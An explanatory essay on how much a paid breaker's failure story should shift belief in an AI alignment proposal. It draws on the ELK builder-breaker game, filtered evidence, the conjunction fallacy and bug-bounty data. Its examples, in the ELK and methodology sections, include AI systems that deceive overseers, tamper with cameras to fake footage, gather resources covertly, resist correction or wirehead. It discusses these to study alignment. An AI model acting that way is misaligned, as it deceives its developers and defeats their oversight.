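# How much a failure story from a paid breaker should shift belief about an AI alignment proposal

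## Builders, breakers and evidence chosen by an interested party

An alignment proposal is a method for training an AI system to do what its developers intend, including in situations they cannot check. Researchers often test such proposals on paper first. One person, the builder, proposes a training method. Another, the breaker, looks for a failure story, which is an account of how an AI trained by that method ends up badly misaligned, acting against what its developers wanted. The breaker may be a colleague, a hired team or another AI system, and the reward may be a salary, a bounty or just credit for a good find.

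Suppose a paid breaker produces a failure story that reviewers consider plausible. Reviewers can learn only part of what they need from reading it closely, because a capable breaker might have written an equally good story about a method that would have worked. How much the story should change their view of the proposal depends on how likely that was. Probability theory has tools for this problem, particularly in work on evidence selected by an interested party.

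### The builder-breaker game

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the fullest description of the game in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group working on alignment theory. They present their own research method as a contest between a builder and a breaker, and illustrate it with a vault.

An AI system runs a vault's sensors and actuators to protect the diamond inside. It contains a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera's view so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system learns to search for plans that lead to them. But a plan that looks good on camera might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the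 predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to train the model to output that hidden information when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room.

One round of the game has five steps, which run as follows for the first strategy that anyone would try.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here the builder attaches a question-answering component to the predictor and trains it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can be confident about what happened. The hope is that honest answers on easy cases will carry over to hard ones.
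2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. In this one, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net (a network of variables linked by probabilities), and the two networks differ. The predictor's network might have a variable for what sits at each point in space, while the human's has one for where the diamond is.
3. The builder describes the component that training should ideally produce in that test case: one that translates the predictor's variables into the human's and answers from the translation.
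4. The breaker describes a bad component that training could produce instead. This one works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, either by pressing the breaker for details until an inconsistency appears or by showing that training would produce the desired component after all.

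In this round the builder has no good reply. On the easy cases, a person who watches the video believes the truth, so the honest translator and the human simulator give identical answers and score equally well in training. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the camera. Then the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which of the two training would find. For them, that is enough reason for the builder to keep working, because the game requires only a plausible failure story, not a probable one.

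To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model has the information that shows the answer is wrong. A theft does not count if it is so slow and strange that people would disagree about whether to call it theft.

Some of the other rules greatly affect how much evidence a breaker's win provides. When the builder defeats a scenario, play returns to step 2 and the breaker offers another, so a failed story does not end the search. Builders also tend to start with a broad idea that covers many possible training strategies. If the breaker struggles to defeat all of them, the builder fills in details, which makes the breaker's job easier. After the first strategy falls, the builder in the ELK report tries three ways of collecting better training data: a human operator who sets out to fool other humans, AI assistants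 that improve human understanding, and people who adopt whatever network predicts best. The breaker finds a counterexample to each. We would expect four wins out of four if all four strategies were flawed, but also if the breaker could beat any strategy.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money to builders rather than breakers. It promised $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample so far, so that a breaker would need a new one to defeat it. In AI companies, though, finding failures can be part of somebody's job. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "alignment stress tests", in which a red team (people whose task is to attack a system or a plan) picks a property that the safety argument for an alignment scheme relies on, then looks for any situation in which that property fails. Where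 the safety argument leaves a detail open, the red team may fill it in however it likes.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

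The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) gives a medical example in which one person is sick for every four who are healthy. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the initial 1:4 odds of being sick by 3 gives 3:4, so a patient who tests positive has a 3/7, or about 43%, probability of being sick.

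How far a positive result should shift belief depends only on the likelihood ratio, which in testing situations like this one is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) puts it. A test that came back positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would leave the patient at the same 43%. A test that caught 90% of the sick would be useless if it also came back positive for 90% of the healthy. Reviewers who receive a failure story are in a similar position, with "flawed" in place of "sick" and "the breaker found a story" in place of the positive result.

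The multiplication is easy, but it is harder to decide exactly what the evidence is, and this is much less obvious with an interested speaker than with a blood test.

### The clever arguer and the ten coin flips

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a sealed box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements but need not disclose everything. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are known to be more likely than empty ones to carry one. The buyer cannot inspect the box, so seemingly should raise the probability of a diamond with each favourable sign. But an arguer with enough signs to choose from could then make the buyer believe anything. Ignoring a true and relevant fact does not seem right either.

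Facts of this kind are filtered evidence, meaning true evidence that someone chose to present because it supports one side. *Filtered Evidence*, a short reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes such evidence as potentially very misleading but still useful if handled with care.

Yudkowsky resolves the puzzle with the example of a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and then truthfully announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. A head is twice as probable from the heads-biased coin as from the tails-biased one, so each head that a listener knows about doubles the odds of a heads bias and each tail halves them. Yudkowsky says the probability of a heads bias after the announcement could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker came to mention those three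 flips. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works out the numbers for two cases.

In one case the speaker always reports flips 4, 6 and 9, however they land. The listener can then treat the reports as if they had seen those flips themselves. Each of the three results doubles the odds, taking them from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

In the other case, the speaker mentions every head and never mentions a tail. The listener can infer that the remaining seven flips were all tails, because the speaker would have announced any heads among them. Doubling the odds for each of the three heads and halving them for each of the seven tails gives 1:16, a probability of about 0.06. The statement is true and worded the same in both cases, but here it is strong evidence for a tails bias.

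A third reporting rule is closer to how a hired advocate behaves. Suppose the speaker wants the listener to believe the coin is biased towards heads. If at least three heads turn up, the speaker announces three of them, chosen at random, and otherwise says nothing. A heads-biased coin produces at least three heads in ten flips about 99.7% of the time, and a tails-biased coin does so about 70% of the time. It doesn't matter which three flips the speaker names, since every trio is equally likely under either bias. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.997/0.70, or about 1.4, and the probability of a heads bias rises from 0.50 to 0.59. The change is small because the speaker could probably have found three heads to announce even if the coin were biased towards tails.

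More flips give the advocate more favourable results to choose from. Davis points out that a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in ten thousand flips. If the listener wrongly trusts the speaker to be impartial, the speaker could persuade them that the coin favours tails by truthfully reporting only those tails.

### Conditioning on the report

To condition on something is to set aside every possibility in which it is false and reweigh the rest. The listener in the coin example goes wrong by conditioning only on the content of the speaker's statement. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* concludes from the example that listeners should condition on the fact that this speaker, following this reporting rule, made the statement. A breaker's reporting rule is the procedure that determines what the breaker searches for, when the search stops and what the breaker passes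 on.

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 and shows there is nothing behind it. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

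Grünwald and Halpern (2003) study the rule more formally in *Updating Probabilities*. They distinguish a "naive" space, which lists only the ways the world might be, from a "sophisticated" space, which also lists what the speaker would say in each of them. Conditioning gives the right answer in the sophisticated space but can fail in the naive one, because hearing someone make a statement can tell you more than learning that the statement is true. They illustrate this with a puzzle in which two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, knowing that the jailer avoids naming c whenever possible. If the jailer names c, then b must be the one who will live, because the jailer would otherwise have named b, and so a will die. If a had learned only that c will die, a would still have had some hope.

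A listener can also safely take the shortcut of conditioning on the bare content exactly when the speaker was equally likely to make the statement in every possible situation in which it is true. The speaker who always reports flips 4, 6 and 9 meets this condition, but the speaker who mentions only heads does not, since that speaker would have said something different if flip 7 had also come up heads. A breaker who passes over every scenario in which the method holds up and reports the one in which it fails usually won't meet it either. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) likewise treats conditioning itself as sound and attributes the error to using a space of possibilities that leaves out how someone selected the information.

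In practice, it is hard to assign probabilities over the larger space. Grünwald and Halpern note that the relevant probabilities are often unclear, such as how often the jailer would name b when b and c are both to die, and that people may not realise they need them until they have heard the statement. Reviewers of an alignment proposal have the same difficulty, because they must estimate what the breaker would have handed over if the proposal had been sound. A wrong estimate can lead to a large error. Davis observes that selective reporting never misleads an ideal reasoner who knows the speaker's rule, but a listener who mistakes the second coin speaker for the first will believe 0.89 when the right figure is 0.06. Dismissing every argument from an interested party would also be a mistake, as Yudkowsky warns.

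For a breaker, the estimate depends on two probabilities. Here, a proposal is flawed if it has a real chance of failing in a realistic training run, and sound otherwise. The hit rate is the probability that, given a flawed proposal, the breaker reports a story the reviewers accept as plausible. The false-alarm rate is the same probability given a sound proposal. If the reviewers know only that the breaker delivered an acceptable story, the likelihood ratio of that report is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Both rates depend on the breaker, the reviewers, the length of the search and the number of attempts the breaker gets. Lenient reviewers, for example, will accept more stories about flawed and sound proposals alike. A search that ends with no acceptable story, called an empty search, is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio depends on the same two rates.

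## What a failure story is evidence for

Reviewers who accept a failure story might take it as evidence for any of three claims. The weakest is that the proposal fails in some consistent scenario, one that contradicts neither itself nor what people know about the world. A stronger claim is that the proposal is flawed, with a real chance of failing in practice. The broadest is that alignment is hard whatever the method.

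The human simulator from the vault example shows that the builder's method can fail, because training could produce such a component. The example does not show how often training would produce one, or whether other methods would have the same problem.

A failure story that survives scrutiny establishes that a consistent failure scenario exists, whatever the breaker's motive. Similarly, the number 9 is a counterexample to the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, even if someone earned a bounty for pointing it out. The other two claims are matters of degree, so reviewers need probabilities to judge them, and these depend partly on how the breaker came to report the story.

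### Any consistent failure counts

Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor would reason more messily than the Bayes net in their breaker's test case. But the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, so they require that the training strategy not fail in it "regardless of how likely that is". The breaker may leave details vague, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, as long as someone could fill them in if asked.

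Christiano (2021) had already described this standard in *My research methodology*. He wants a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with the AI strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction. One algorithm he rejected works like the vault system, and in his failure story the AI covertly gathers resources and uses them to fake what the cameras show. He rejected the algorithm because he saw no contradiction between the story and anything he knew about the world. He also thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off, but the rejection did not depend on that estimate.

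Christiano's main reason for such a high standard is that most techniques for avoiding misalignment depend on unsettled facts about what neural networks learn and how this changes as they grow. He would like a method that works however those facts turn out. Christiano and colleagues add that a method suited to human-level AI might break down soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to develop another. The standard also makes research faster. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can use toy cases, since the algorithm has to work in those too.

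Rejecting every method that has a plausible failure story may be a good way to search for methods, but a rejected method might still work in practice. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. That implies a 50–75% chance that every strategy researchers found would have such a story, including any that would have worked.

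Concluding that a proposal "might well fail" because it "can fail" takes a further premise, and Christiano offers one. He expects capable neural networks to take some steps that resemble simulating physics or deducing everything from axioms, though he doesn't expect them to do either literally. He also doubts that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. Christiano and colleagues likewise think it would be odd for a method to work on realistic predictors but fail on a Bayes net. If they are right, failure in a toy case is also evidence about real training runs. But the premise is a judgement about neural networks that the story does not support, so a reviewer can accept the story and still reject the premise.

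Even Christiano could have a failure story for an approach without expecting the approach to fail. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked him how he could tell when a story was compelling enough to look for another algorithm. Shah had in mind iterated amplification, a method that uses AI assistants to help people evaluate outcomes. People had raised hard cases for it early on, such as translating between two languages with the help of people who know only one of them. The story that Christiano later told against it seemed to Shah to be mostly a clearer version of the same objection, so Shah asked what had changed. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", and that he had probably always been able to tell a failure story about amplification. Yet until mid-2017 he had thought that something like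 it might work without too many big changes.

Another commenter proposed a five-step scale of standards. A lab at the lowest step is satisfied once it can tell a story about how its scheme works. A lab at the second step looks hard for failures and stops if failure does not seem the most likely outcome. Christiano's standard, that nobody can think of a plausible failure, is the third. A lab at the fourth step rejects a scheme if any failure is logically and physically possible, and a lab at the fifth also wants an explicit argument for safety from concrete and highly likely premises. Christiano saw no need for a firm line between "plausible" and "possible". But the choice of standard matters a lot when weighing a breaker's report, because an acceptable failure story is much easier to find under a strict standard than a lenient one.

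### A story that broke and was replaced

Christiano's work on imitative generalization shows what reviewers gain by checking a story. The method responds to a weakness in iterated amplification. An AI that learns to predict video may learn a model of the world so complicated that no assistant can break it into pieces and explain it, so people can't tell whether a plan tampers with the cameras. In imitative generalization, developers search only among models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. They look for one that seems plausible to the person and lets the person predict the next pixel of the video. The hope is that this person could then also work out whether someone has hacked the camera.

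In Christiano's failure story, the AI learns a model of the world at the level of atoms and predicts things like human behaviour by simulating the atoms involved. The simulated world includes the computer that holds the video data, and the data happens to be easy to read off the simulated computer. The AI learns how to do this but learns nothing explicit about how atoms relate to higher-level things such as people or diamonds. A person who uses the model to predict the video needs all the low-level facts. Facts that connect atoms to the things people care about would not improve the predictions but would make the model more complicated and so lower its prior probability. The search therefore favours a model without them, and the person can predict the video well without knowing whether the camera shows the truth.

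After a little inspection, Christiano found that the story was inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the underlying difficulty remained. Although an AI has to reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, its model could still be lower-level than people's, or simpler but alien to them. Facts connecting the model to human concepts would again add complexity without improving the predictions. Christiano concluded that this version of the story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

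The check removed an impossible assumption and showed that the failure did not depend on it. The repaired story also covers more cases, since atomic simulation is only one of many ways a model can be alien to people. A reviewer who stopped after finding the inconsistency would have cleared the method too early.

The check did not measure how often a trained network would end up with such a model. Christiano calls the story more exotic than his others and tells it partly to show how far he is willing to stretch the word "plausible". He also acknowledges that further detail might expose another contradiction. Because nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a computer scientist can specify a graph, confidence even in the claim that a consistent failure exists should depend on how well the story has been checked.

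### Putting probabilities into the game

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes a probabilistic version of the game. The builder argues that the method will probably work and has to state the assumptions that make failure improbable. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but the players also ask whether a counterexample is probable enough to undermine one of those assumptions.

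Suppose the builder's argument needs at least one coin in a series to land heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten flips, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which Demski thinks might be unacceptably high. With a billion flips, the probability starts with about 300 million zeros after the decimal point, and the builder can ignore it. Under the worst-case standard, the same objection would defeat the argument in both cases.

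An improbable story can still matter if it stands for many others. If fifty similar, mutually exclusive stories each have a probability of 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that one of them comes true. The human simulator belongs to a large family of such stories. The feedback used to train an AI is consistent with an AI that behaves as people want, but it is equally consistent with one that models the feedback process in detail and aims for good feedback. The second kind of AI might manipulate its evaluators or seize control of its own reward signal (wireheading).

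Demski warns against reading these stories as predictions. A newcomer to the literature might think alignment researchers are confident that AI systems trained with rewards will wirehead, when the point is only that reward signals cannot rule it out. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't, so neither story shows what the breaker believes AI systems will do.

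The alignment researcher Alex Turner asked in the comments whether those two failures were equally probable. Turner's main complaint was that the game encourages people to "repeatedly condition on speculative dangers" until they are considering only a tiny and contorted set of solutions. One example was a network that first learns by prediction and imitation and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. Turner conjectured that it would not yet be modelling its own training process in detail. If the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, it might never develop a tendency to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner accepted that this argument could be wrong. But people who play the game often seem to conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training with rewards) won't work, when they could run experiments to find out which settings would make it work.

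Players who reject a method because of one failure story are treating a danger with a probability of perhaps 10% as a certainty. After five rounds, they may have rejected five methods that each had a 90% chance of avoiding the danger they rejected it for.

Demski replied that the builder can answer a counterexample with the kind of argument Turner had given. If an experiment could test a disputed assumption, the builder can run it next. Any bias might come from how people play the game, if they treat counterexamples as decisive and forget to return to rejected ideas when they get stuck elsewhere. Turner partly conceded, agreeing that the criticism applied to the game as Turner remembered people playing it and not to its ideal form.

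Demski and Turner still disagreed more about experiments. Demski doubted that researchers can extend observations of today's systems to highly capable future ones with high confidence, and compared doing so to guessing the landscape beyond the next hill. Reviewers who share that doubt will keep giving a failure story some weight even after a reassuring experiment, while those closer to Turner's view may dismiss the story.

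### Stories that would defeat any method

Some stories are so general that they bear on alignment as a whole more than on the proposal under review. For example, in the same discussion, Demski suggested that a large enough network already contains parts that embody the wanted goal and parts that embody the unwanted one, so training has to distinguish between them. Turner pointed out that people could make a similar argument against any loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), in which case none would be safe. Someone replied that this was perhaps the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard. Turner thought the argument was wrong, because early training could strengthen an enormous range of other motivations. Either way, a story like this gives reviewers little reason to prefer one proposal to another.

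When Christiano has a failure story for every algorithm he can think of, he tries to combine the stories into an account of why alignment could be impossible. He counts this as a second kind of victory, because it might reveal the fundamental difficulties. Separate stories would be weaker evidence that alignment is impossible, since each failure might have its own remedy. Even a successful account would concern only the worst case. It would show that no method works in every plausible scenario, but some methods may still work in the scenarios that actually arise.

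### Why detail makes a story convincing

Christiano recommends adding detail to failure stories because it helps expose contradictions. For the story about faked camera footage, he suggests that the AI might change configuration files to create a security hole and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Adding such details is a good way to test whether the story is consistent, but it makes the story's probability harder to judge.

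Adding a detail to a failure story cannot make the story more probable, because the detail also has to come true (the conjunction rule). If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The version with the email is therefore less probable than the bare claim that the AI fakes the footage somehow, though it may well seem more probable.

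Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated this error repeatedly. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. They argued that people judge probability by how well a description fits, and Linda sounds much more like a feminist than a bank teller.

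To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason for that reading. Still, 82% rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Statistical training helped, as only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error on the same scale. Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error among practising physicians. On average, they ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time.

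Later evidence suggests that the effect depends on the material. A 2021 study by Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated a 2001 experiment on whether the effect disappears when people estimate frequencies. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, another fictional person. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

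Tversky and Kahneman also ran experiments on forecasts, which are closer to failure stories. In 1982 they asked some students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Others estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The geometric means of the estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake. At a forecasting congress where most participants were professional analysts, one group put the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. Naming a cause more than tripled the estimate, even though an invasion and a break together are less probable than a break alone.

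Tversky and Kahneman concluded that scenarios can help establish that an outcome is feasible but can be highly misleading about its probability. They also noted that people tend to judge an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Reviewers might therefore overestimate the probability of the failure story they read and still underestimate the total chance that the proposal fails.

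*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a more general account, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. An event's judged probability rises when its description is broken down into specific possibilities, which the paper calls unpacking, and falls when the alternatives are unpacked.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They gave 59 hospital physicians the same facts about a young woman with abdominal pain and asked how likely each diagnosis on a list was. Some physicians got a short list of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest got a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions, which the short list left under "none of the above". The short-list group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%,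 while the long-list group gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis fell from 31% with the short list to 16% with the long one.

In another experiment, 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack. The outcomes ranged from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about just two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the average estimates added up to 99%. This suggests that people discount possibilities nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overestimating whatever they are asked about.

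The same thing could easily happen with a failure story, which describes in detail one way training could go wrong and leaves everything else unspecified. The experiments did not involve alignment researchers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown, but the physicians' results give little reason to expect expertise to remove it. Redelmeier and colleagues advise clinicians to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail and to unpack the alternatives to the diagnosis they have in mind. In the vault example, reviewers could describe how training might produce the honest translator in as much detail as the breaker gave for the human simulator before estimating the probability of each.

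## How far a story from a paid breaker should move belief

Suppose reviewers think a proposal is as likely to be flawed as sound, and then a paid breaker gives them a failure story they find plausible. To work out how much the story should change their belief, imagine the breaker examining 200 proposals, 100 flawed and 100 sound.

Suppose 100 proposals are flawed and 100 are sound. A prolific breaker with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 80% would deliver acceptable stories about 95 of the flawed proposals and 80 of the sound ones. A story from this breaker should therefore raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to 95/175, or about 54%. A selective breaker with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would deliver stories about 60 of the flawed proposals and 5 of the sound ones, so a story from this breaker should raise the probability to 60/65, or about 92%.

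Bayes' rule gives the same answers. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, for the prolific breaker and 0.60/0.05, or 12, for the selective one. The prolific breaker misses far fewer flaws but also tells failure stories about most sound proposals.

Errors in the false-alarm rate usually distort the likelihood ratio most. If the selective breaker never missed a flaw, the ratio would rise only from 12 to 20, but a false-alarm rate of 30% would cut it to 2. Reviewers who think 5% and 30% are equally likely should use the average rate, 17.5%, which gives a ratio of 3.4 and a 77% probability that the proposal is flawed. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 7, which is too high because a breaker with the higher rate would produce most of the stories about sound proposals.

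### Why a longer search makes a story weaker

A breaker can reach a false-alarm rate of 80% by trying many times. Suppose each attempt at a story has a probability *a* of producing an acceptable one if the proposal is flawed, and a smaller probability *b* if it is sound. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ for a flawed proposal, which is the hit rate, and 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ for a sound one, which is the false-alarm rate.

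With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.02, a single attempt is five times as likely to succeed against a flawed proposal as against a sound one. The last column assumes that reviewers start at 50% and learn only that the breaker found at least one acceptable story.

| Attempts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 3.6 | 78% |
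| 50 | 99.5% | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 1.15 | 54% |

If the proposal is flawed, the breaker has almost certainly found a story after 50 attempts, so further attempts can hardly raise the hit rate. But the next 50 raise the false-alarm rate from 64% to 87%. As attempts continue, both rates approach 100%, so their ratio approaches 1. If a breaker is certain to keep going until they find a story, reviewers learn nothing from the fact that they found one.

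The longer a breaker searches, the less the mere fact of finding a story counts against the proposal, but long searches are still useful. A single attempt misses 90% of flawed proposals, and finding nothing in a long search is stronger evidence for a proposal than finding nothing in a short one. A story can also help the builder repair the method, however long it took to find.

Scientists face the same problem when several teams test one hypothesis and people hear only about the positive results. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a formula for the probability that such a finding is true, which in odds form is identical to the one above. The statistical power of a study (its chance of detecting a real effect) replaces *a*, and the significance threshold replaces *b*. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, a positive result from a single team has a likelihood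 ratio of 16. If people learn just that at least one of ten teams got a positive result, the ratio is only about 2.5.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's model severely understates how much evidence studies can provide. A model that only sorts failure stories into acceptable and unacceptable could have a similar fault, because it gives a devastating story no more weight than one that barely passes.

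The assumption that attempts are independent is also too simple. A breaker tries the best ideas first and then reworks them, so a hundred attempts may contain far fewer distinct ideas. More importantly, the ratio falls to 1 only if every sound proposal has an acceptable failure story. If half of them had none, the false-alarm rate could never exceed 50%. The ratio would then level off at about 2, and a story found by even an exhaustive search would raise reviewers' belief that the proposal is flawed from 50% to 67%. The share of sound proposals with no acceptable story depends largely on the standard for accepting one. When any consistent failure counts, that share may be very small.

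### What the attempt number adds

The figures in the table depend on a reporting rule under which the breaker says only that there is a story. Suppose the breaker also discloses that the first acceptable story came on attempt *m*. For a flawed proposal, the probability of that is (1 − *a*)ᵐ⁻¹ × *a*, since the earlier attempts all had to fail. Dividing by the same expression for a sound proposal gives, with the numbers used above:

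likelihood ratio = 5 × (0.9/0.98)ᵐ⁻¹

The success multiplies the odds of a flaw by 5, and each failure before it multiplies them by about 0.92. The combined likelihood ratio is 5 if the first attempt succeeded and 2.3 if the first success came on the tenth. It reaches 1 around attempt 20, so a first success there should not change the reviewers' belief. If the first success came on attempt 30, the ratio is 0.42 and the probability of a flaw should fall from 50% to 30%.

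An acceptable failure story can count in a proposal's favour if the breaker found it only after 29 failed attempts, because that many failures would be surprising if the proposal were flawed. The same story can raise the probability of a flaw, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how many attempts it took to find. When a breaker with a budget of 50 attempts doesn't report the attempt number, reviewers have to average over early and late finds, which gives the 1.6 in the table.

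They would learn even more from a full record. A hundred attempts should produce about ten acceptable stories if the proposal is flawed and about two if it is sound. If the breaker ran all hundred and reported exactly ten successes, the likelihood ratio would be about 4,600 to 1 in favour of a flaw. Exactly two successes would give about 170 to 1 against a flaw. The report "I found a story" would be true in both cases, and its likelihood ratio is 1.15. The extreme figures depend heavily on the independence assumption and on knowing *a* and *b*, but they give some idea of how much information a one-line report omits.

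A breaker who wants the story to have an impact has a reason to leave out how many attempts it took. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), an economic theory paper, models a sender who may run extra experiments, up to a number that only the sender knows. The receiver sees an extra experiment only if the sender discloses its outcome. The paper defines the receiver's "naive belief" as what the receiver would think if they assumed the sender had disclosed everything. Reviewers with a naive belief would take a single story to be the result of a single attempt and move to 83%, even if it took a hundred attempts and the right figure was 54%.

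### Payment, low bars and cheap stories

Paying per story gives the breaker a reason to keep trying for as long as the expected reward justifies another attempt. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) similarly suggests that people who want to persuade may collect too much data precisely when it is "cheap and plentiful", because having more data gives them more to select from.

Payment can also change *a* and *b*. A breaker on a fixed salary may drop a story that seems far-fetched, but one who earns a fee for every accepted story has a reason to spend another hour adding details that make it seem more probable, then submit it. This would make an accepted story more likely for both flawed and sound proposals, and *b* can rise by a larger proportion because it starts lower.

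A low bar for plausibility also weakens the evidence. Suppose reviewers relax their standard so that a further 10% of attempts pass whether or not the proposal is flawed. Then *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and *b* from 0.02 to 0.12. The ratio drops from 5 to 1.7 for a single attempt and from 3.6 to about 1.2 for a ten-attempt search, even though the breaker's ability to find real flaws hasn't changed.

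Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws in software, give some idea of what reviewers have to filter out. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) analyses Google's programmes, where security engineers assess every submission. Most reports did not turn up a product bug. Google can offer money for flaws without believing every claimant because its engineers can inspect the software, but reviewers of alignment proposals usually have much less to inspect.

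Each attempt takes less work with AI, and the experience of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, suggests that the effect on *a* and *b* depends on how good the AI is. During 2025 the project received a growing number of worthless AI-written reports, and it closed its bounty at the start of February 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), reports then arrived about twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all of them involved AI, but the maintainers confirmed 15–16% as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. Weak tools had mostly added false reports, which raises *b*, while better tools also find real flaws, which raises *a*. Because the bounty ended at about the time the tools improved, curl's figures can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of better AI.

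Even good tools can find problems that hardly matter. In November 2026 an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their bar for even a low-severity vulnerability, partly because AI models kept finding strange sequences of options that no real application was likely to use. Many failure stories likewise describe a failure that is possible but whose conditions may never arise. If the maintainers had counted any reproducible misbehaviour as a vulnerability, the same search would have produced about eight times as many successes, with no change in the danger to users.

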